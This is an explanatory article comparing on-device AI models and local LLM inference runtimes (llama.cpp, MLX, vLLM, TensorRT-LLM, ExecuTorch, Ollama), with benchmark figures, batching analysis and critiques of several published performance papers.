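### AI that ships with the device

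Much of the AI on phones and new computers does not use llama.cpp. Apple, Google and Microsoft each include a model with their operating system, and apps call the model through that system. These models run on software that the three companies developed for their own systems.

Apple opened its model to other developers in 2025 through its Foundation Models framework. The model had about 3 billion weights, and Apple trained it to work with most of them stored in only 2 bits. At 2 bits each, 3 billion weights take up about 0.75 GB. Google's equivalent is Gemini Nano. On Android, a system service called AICore stores the model and runs it for any app that calls it. Google also supplies Gemini Nano to its desktop Chrome browser. Microsoft provides Phi Silica on Copilot+ PCs, which have a processor designed for AI. Meta, which has no phone operating system, runs models inside its apps with its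 own runtime, ExecuTorch.

When a model is built into a device, developers don't need to include a file of several gigabytes in their apps, and all the apps on the device can share one copy. But developers have to accept the model that the device's maker has chosen, and can reach only people with recent devices. With llama.cpp, they can choose among thousands of models and support older computers, but each user has to download the model and have enough memory for it. These tradeoffs help explain why Microsoft offers Phi Silica and also publishes a guide to llama.cpp.

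The built-in models could easily have the larger reach. In January 2026 Apple reported more than 2.5 billion active devices. Most could not run its model, which needs at least an iPhone 15 Pro or a Mac with Apple's own chips, but even 1% would be 25 million devices, almost three times Ollama's monthly figure. However, this compares devices that can run a model with people who chose to run one, and an owner may never use a feature that depends on the built-in model.

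### What models on people's own devices can do

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a single high-end gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, matched the best models available 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the practical gap may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models than large ones to do well on particular tests.

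In *Intelligence per Watt* (November 2025), Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues tested more than 20 local models on eight kinds of chip, using a million real questions that people had asked chatbots. Local models could answer 23.2% of them accurately in 2023 and 71.3% in 2025. Accuracy per watt rose 5.3 times over the same period, with better models contributing a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7. Data-centre chips running the same models still achieved at least 1.4 times the accuracy per watt of local chips.

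Each question in the study needed only one reply, but coding agents have the harder job of completing tasks with many steps. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes, it will complete a 20-step task only about 36% of the time. A model can therefore answer most everyday questions well and still be a poor agent, as Hegghammer found.

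## How does llama.cpp compare with MLX, vLLM, ExecuTorch and other runtimes?

For one person using one model, llama.cpp is often among the fastest runtimes. It falls behind when several people share a machine, and on phones with a separate AI processor. On Macs, Apple's MLX is probably a little faster, though the published tests overstate its lead. Much of this is because the runtimes' developers had different goals.

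MLX is an array framework, a library for calculating with large grids of numbers. Researchers can use it to train models as well as run them, and a companion library, mlx-lm, handles language models. Apple's *MLX* lists memory as a notable difference from other frameworks. On a PC with a separate graphics card, a program has to copy data to the card before the card can work on it. On Apple's machines, the CPU and GPU share memory, so either can use an MLX array without copying it. MLX is also "lazy", meaning that it records each calculation and carries it out only when the program needs the result. It can then combine several steps into one pass over the data, which reduces memory access.

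Comparisons often include three other runtimes. MLC-LLM uses a compiler to generate code for each model and device, including phones and web browsers. ExLlamaV3, the successor to the ExLlama that early hobbyists used, runs models in its own compact format on consumer Nvidia cards. TensorRT-LLM is Nvidia's runtime for its own chips.

### Why several users change the ranking

vLLM began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, for companies that answer many people at once. Its speed comes mainly from batching. Instead of fetching a conventional model's weights again for each user's token, a runtime with *B* users waiting can fetch them once and compute a token for everybody. Each user has a separate KV cache, though, and the runtime must read all of those. If the weights take up *W* gigabytes and each cache *K*, then

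total tokens per second ≤ *B* × memory bandwidth ÷ (*W* + *B* × *K*)

While the caches are small compared with the weights, total output grows almost *B*-fold. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, use a model whose 13 billion weights take up 26 GB at 16 bits. A full conversation of 2,048 tokens needs a 1.6 GB cache. Going from one conversation to seven multiplies the ceiling on total output by 5.2. Each further user adds less, and the total can never exceed the bandwidth divided by *K*. Computation often becomes the limit first, because each user adds arithmetic but no extra reading of the weights.

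Seven full conversations are also about the most that fit beside this model on a 40 GB graphics card, so wasted cache memory reduces the number of users the card can serve. Because the length of an answer can't be known in advance, older systems reserved an unbroken stretch of memory for each conversation, large enough for the longest one possible. Kwon and colleagues found that only 20 to 38% of the cache memory in these systems held tokens. vLLM instead divides the cache into small blocks and allocates another only when a conversation needs it. A table records where the blocks are, much as an operating system keeps track of pages of memory. Requests that begin with the same text can share blocks.

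vLLM also uses continuous batching, a technique from earlier systems. After each token, finished requests leave the batch and waiting ones join, so nobody has to wait for the longest answer to end. Altogether, vLLM produced two to four times as much output as the best earlier systems with the same delay. A survey, *LLM Inference Serving* (2024), calls its paged cache an industry norm and lists TensorRT-LLM among the runtimes that support one. None of this does much for a person chatting alone.

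### One person's test on a DGX Spark

The clearest published example of the reversal is a hobby project. *Day 11｜地端 AI 三大推論引擎綜合評測，同場加映神秘嘉賓* (ivanusto, August 2026) compared three runtimes running OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on a DGX Spark, a small Nvidia desktop computer with 128 GB of memory. For one user, llama.cpp decoded 60.6 tokens per second, vLLM 34.3 and TensorRT-LLM 32.3. The order was reversed for prefill. With a 2,048-token prompt, llama.cpp processed 1,907 tokens per second, vLLM 4,093 and TensorRT-LLM 4,912. With a prompt four times as long, TensorRT-LLM reached 6,278.

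llama.cpp's real lead in decode is smaller than those numbers suggest. The 60.6 comes from a benchmark program that bypasses llama.cpp's server, while the other two runtimes answered through theirs. Through its server, llama.cpp managed 55.6. The files may also have differed. All three runtimes used a 4-bit format called MXFP4, but ivanusto's GGUF file kept the attention layers at 8 bits, and OpenAI's original release keeps them at 16. In a side test, switching to the file with 8-bit attention made Ollama 19% faster. If vLLM loaded OpenAI's release, it had more bytes to read for every token.

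ivanusto then sent several requests at once. The table gives the total output in tokens per second, with the wait for the first token in brackets. About 99% of requests waited no longer than this.

| Runtime | 1 request | 4 requests | 8 requests | 16 requests | 32 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | 36.4 (1.1 s) | 48.3 (4.7 s) | 51.7 (9.1 s) | 56.8 (18.8 s) | 67.7 (39.7 s) |
| vLLM | 30.0 (0.5 s) | 64.4 (2.0 s) | 81.4 (3.9 s) | 101.5 (7.9 s) | 126.0 (16.2 s) |
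| TensorRT-LLM | 29.3 (0.4 s) | 58.8 (1.6 s) | 80.0 (3.2 s) | 103.7 (6.3 s) | 115.1 (27.7 s) |

llama.cpp is ahead with one request and behind by four. With 32, it produces only 1.9 times its single-request output, compared with 4.2 times for vLLM. It also dropped three of 64 connections at each of the two highest levels.

Even vLLM's gain is far below 32-fold, probably partly because of the model's design. gpt-oss-120b is a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through four of the 128 sub-networks in a layer, and different users' tokens use different sub-networks. If the choices were random, 32 tokens would use about 82 of the 128, so the runtime would read about 20 times as many of these weights as for one user. A conventional model should therefore gain more from batching.

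Some settings also differed. vLLM stored its KV cache in 8 bits, whereas TensorRT-LLM needed 16 and had room for only 22 of the 32 requests. The other ten had to queue, which explains TensorRT-LLM's long wait with 32 requests.

ivanusto recommends llama.cpp for one person and vLLM for a group. He also recommends vLLM for agents, which resend long prompts and often run several requests in parallel, but he reasoned this from the measurements and did not test any agents. It is one person's work on one machine and one model, and on Nvidia hardware, where vLLM and TensorRT-LLM are most at home. The direction of the result is what the batching argument predicts, but the exact crossover could easily be different elsewhere.

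In the same post's test, Ollama decoded 39.2 tokens per second with its default settings, 29% fewer than ivanusto's own build of llama.cpp. Changing the model file closed about half of the gap, and compiling llama.cpp specifically for the machine's chip closed nearly all the rest. The tuning options that users often debate made a 0.1% difference. Ollama did much worse with eight simultaneous requests, because by default it handled them one at a time.

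### On Macs, a smaller lead than the papers report

Rankings on Apple's machines are harder to establish. *Production-Grade Local LLM Inference on Apple Silicon* (Rajesh, Jodhpurkar and colleagues, 2025) compares five runtimes on a Mac Studio with an M2 Ultra chip. The tests were run in November 2025, mainly with a Qwen model of 3 billion weights. The paper reports about 230 tokens per second for MLX, 190 for MLC-LLM, 150 for llama.cpp with short prompts, and 20 to 40 for Ollama. It concludes that only MLX and MLC-LLM are ready for production use.

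The paper has too many problems to be strong evidence. It says that llama.cpp has no web server and processes one request at a time, but llama.cpp's documentation for an earlier build than the one tested describes a web server with continuous batching for several users. For a 100,000-token prompt, the paper gives Ollama's time to first token as more than 50 seconds in one passage and 2.1 seconds in another.

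They also describe MLX's KV cache as a moving window that keeps 4,000 tokens by default. With that setting, MLX would discard most of a long prompt before writing its answer, while a runtime with a full cache would read the whole cache for every token. MLX's steady speed on long prompts would then be partly due to doing less work.

One of their speeds looks physically impossible. They report that MLC-LLM ran a 3-billion-weight model at 16 bits at about 190 tokens per second. The weights take up about 6 GB, and the M2 Ultra's memory bandwidth is 800 GB per second, which limits a single answer to roughly 130 tokens per second. The Ollama result is also strange, because Ollama and llama.cpp both relied on ggml at the time, and a gap of four to seven times is hard to reconcile with ivanusto's 29%.

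Barrios (2026), in *Native LLM and MLLM Inference at Scale on Apple Silicon*, makes a more careful case for MLX. The January 2026 paper introduces vllm-mlx, a server that Barrios built on top of mlx-lm, and reports that on an M4 Max it was 21 to 87% faster than llama.cpp across eight models. (The paper's table prints a speedup of 17% for one model, but the speeds beside it give 22%.)

Those percentages apply to Barrios's server, not to MLX in general. In the same table, plain mlx-lm was only 4 to 27% faster than llama.cpp on seven of the eight models, and it was 14% slower on Gemma 3 4B. It's also unclear whether the table measures single requests. It lists vllm-mlx at 525 tokens per second with the smallest Qwen model, but in Barrios's test of simultaneous requests, the same model ran at 441 when there was only one request.

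The file formats explain some of the rest. llama.cpp ran Q4_K_M files, which take about 4.9 bits per weight, while MLX's usual 4-bit format takes 4.5, so MLX read about 8% fewer bytes per token. On the four conventional models between 1 and 8 billion weights where mlx-lm was ahead, it led by 4 to 9%, and the format alone could account for nearly all of that. Its 19% lead on the two mixture-of-experts models is harder to explain by format.

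Barrios also states, wrongly, that llama.cpp lacks continuous batching and processes requests in sequence. llama.cpp's server documentation from August 2024 already lists the feature, and it is on by default in *llama server*. ivanusto's results suggest a better criticism, that llama.cpp gains little from continuous batching. With 16 requests, vllm-mlx produced 3.7 times its single-request output on the smallest Qwen model and 2.6 times on one with 8 billion weights. Barrios gives no matching figures for llama.cpp on a Mac.

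### Ollama's move to MLX

Ollama's adoption of MLX probably mattered more to Mac users than either paper. On 30 March 2026, Ollama (2026) released a preview that ran on MLX instead of its own ggml-based engine. Ollama wanted to make better use of Apple's shared memory and the M5 chip's new circuits for matrix arithmetic. At first the preview accelerated only one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and needed a Mac with more than 32 GB of memory.

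The announcement reported a large speedup, but Ollama had changed both the engine and the model's format. The old engine ran the model in Q4_K_M, and the new one ran it in NVFP4, a 4-bit format from Nvidia. A different format changes how many bytes the chip has to read and how much work it takes to unpack them. Some of the speedup may come from MLX and some from NVFP4, and Ollama would have had to run both engines with the same format to separate the two effects. The test is also weak evidence about llama.cpp, since the slower engine was Ollama's own.

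Ollama (2026) also reported in June that NVFP4 roughly halved the quality loss from quantization compared with Q4_K_M, in a test with Gemma 4 12B. The same update made the MLX engine up to 20% faster by combining several operations into one. The engine also began saving snapshots of the model's state at points in a conversation that an agent is likely to return to. An agent resends its whole transcript with every tool call, and the snapshots mean the model doesn't have to reprocess all of it. GGUF models in Ollama now run on llama.cpp again, so a Mac user may be using either runtime without knowing which.

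### ExecuTorch and phones

Most researchers write models in PyTorch, a Python framework that is far too bulky for a phone. llama.cpp's contributors therefore rewrite each model architecture in C++, while Meta's ExecuTorch converts the original PyTorch model automatically before it reaches the device.

*ExecuTorch* (Nachin, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software prepares a model to run on a device. PyTorch first traces the model and records it as a fixed graph built from fewer than 300 basic operations. The software for each kind of chip declares which operations it can handle. ExecuTorch finds the parts of the graph that match, and the chip's own compiler translates them. Anything left over runs on the main processor. ExecuTorch also decides in advance where in memory each intermediate result will go, then writes everything to one file. On the device, a small program just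 follows a list of instructions. On a Raspberry Pi Pico 2, a hobbyist circuit board with 520 KiB of working memory, that program took up 13 to 26 KiB.

This saves the rewriting but makes the result less portable. A file compiled for Qualcomm's AI processor may not run on a phone with MediaTek's, so an app's developer may have to supply several versions, whereas a GGUF file works on any hardware that llama.cpp supports. Models whose steps depend on the data they receive can also need changes before PyTorch can trace them.

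ExecuTorch 1.0 came out on 22 October 2025. PyTorch's *Introducing ExecuTorch 1.0* (2025) presents it as stable enough for commercial products, and quotes a Hugging Face executive who said that over 80% of the most downloaded language models suited to small devices ran on it without changes. Meta was already using ExecuTorch in Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and Facebook, for features that reach billions of people. According to Meta's *ExecuTorch Adoption in Reality Labs* (2025), it also runs models in Quest headsets and in Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses. Many of these models track hands, estimate depth or recognise printed text. They are not language models, and llama.cpp was never meant for these jobs.

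Nachin and colleagues compared the two runtimes on a Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra. The table shows the fastest of three runs with Llama 3.2 1B, in tokens per second. An NPU, or neural processing unit, is a processor designed for AI.

| Processor | ExecuTorch prefill | llama.cpp prefill | ExecuTorch decode | llama.cpp decode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main processor | 529 | 538 | 67 | 67 |
| Graphics processor | 931 | 1,093 | 59 | 42 |
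| NPU | 2,977 | 374 | 47 | 26 |

ExecuTorch and llama.cpp are level on the main processor with one model, and llama.cpp decoded faster with the other two models in the test. On the NPU, ExecuTorch processed the prompt eight times as fast as llama.cpp, though the number formats differed. It also processed the prompt about five times as fast on the graphics processor of a Google Pixel 9 Pro XL, because llama.cpp had optimised code only for Qualcomm's graphics chips. Nachin and most of the other authors work at Meta, but they also report the results that favour llama.cpp.

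Independent measurements support the main finding about NPUs. *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (Cai, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested llama.cpp and four other runtimes, though not ExecuTorch, on four phones with Qualcomm chips. On a OnePlus 15, Qualcomm's own GENIE processed a prompt at 1,464 tokens per second on the NPU, compared with 115 for llama.cpp. The researchers traced the gap to llama.cpp's source code, which used only the NPU's vector unit and not its much more powerful matrix unit. Two of the five models tested also produced nonsense when run with llama.cpp's NPU code, which its developers still label experimental.

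The NPU was worse than the main processor at generating the answer, however. With the same phone and model, llama.cpp on the main processor decoded 55.7 tokens per second, while GENIE on the NPU decoded 23 and used over three times as much energy per token. Decoding speed depends on how fast the processor can read from main memory, and in the researchers' tests on a Xiaomi 15, the NPU read about 40 GB per second and the main processor 57 to 60. The researchers give llama.cpp's own decoding speed on the NPU as 22.8 tokens per second in the text and 33.3 in a table, both well below 55.7. The best arrangement would be to process the prompt on the NPU and generate the answer on the main processor.

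### The rivals are starting to overlap

These runtimes are less separate than their origins suggest. MLX now has a version for Nvidia cards on Linux, and vLLM has a plugin for Macs that uses MLX for its calculations. The evidence on how well vLLM runs on Macs is mixed. In Barrios's tests, the plugin beat llama.cpp on six of seven models, but *Day 13* (oblivionis, 2026) cites a comparison by Docker in which llama.cpp was 1.2 to 1.3 times faster on a model with a billion weights.

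Competing runtimes have also begun to read llama.cpp's file format, GGUF, but with limits. According to its *GGUF* guide, vLLM's Mac plugin accepts only three of the simpler quantization types. It rejects all mixture-of-experts models and the K-quants that most people download, and it usually needs the tokenizer and settings from somewhere else. The vLLM project once warned that its GGUF support on Nvidia and AMD cards was "highly experimental and under-optimized", and has since moved that support into a separate plugin.

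gmlx, a smaller project, goes further and runs K-quant and IQ files on MLX without converting them. Its developer claims that it is faster than llama.cpp on the same file. That is at least the right kind of test, because it changes the runtime and leaves the format alone.

Such tests are still rare. oblivionis tried to compare one model on a Mac, a desktop with an Nvidia RTX 4070 Ti, and a DGX Spark, using the best runtime for each. The fastest file format differed between machines, so any difference in speed could have come from the file, the runtime or the hardware. Only llama.cpp with a GGUF file ran properly on all three, though it was not necessarily the fastest choice on any of them.
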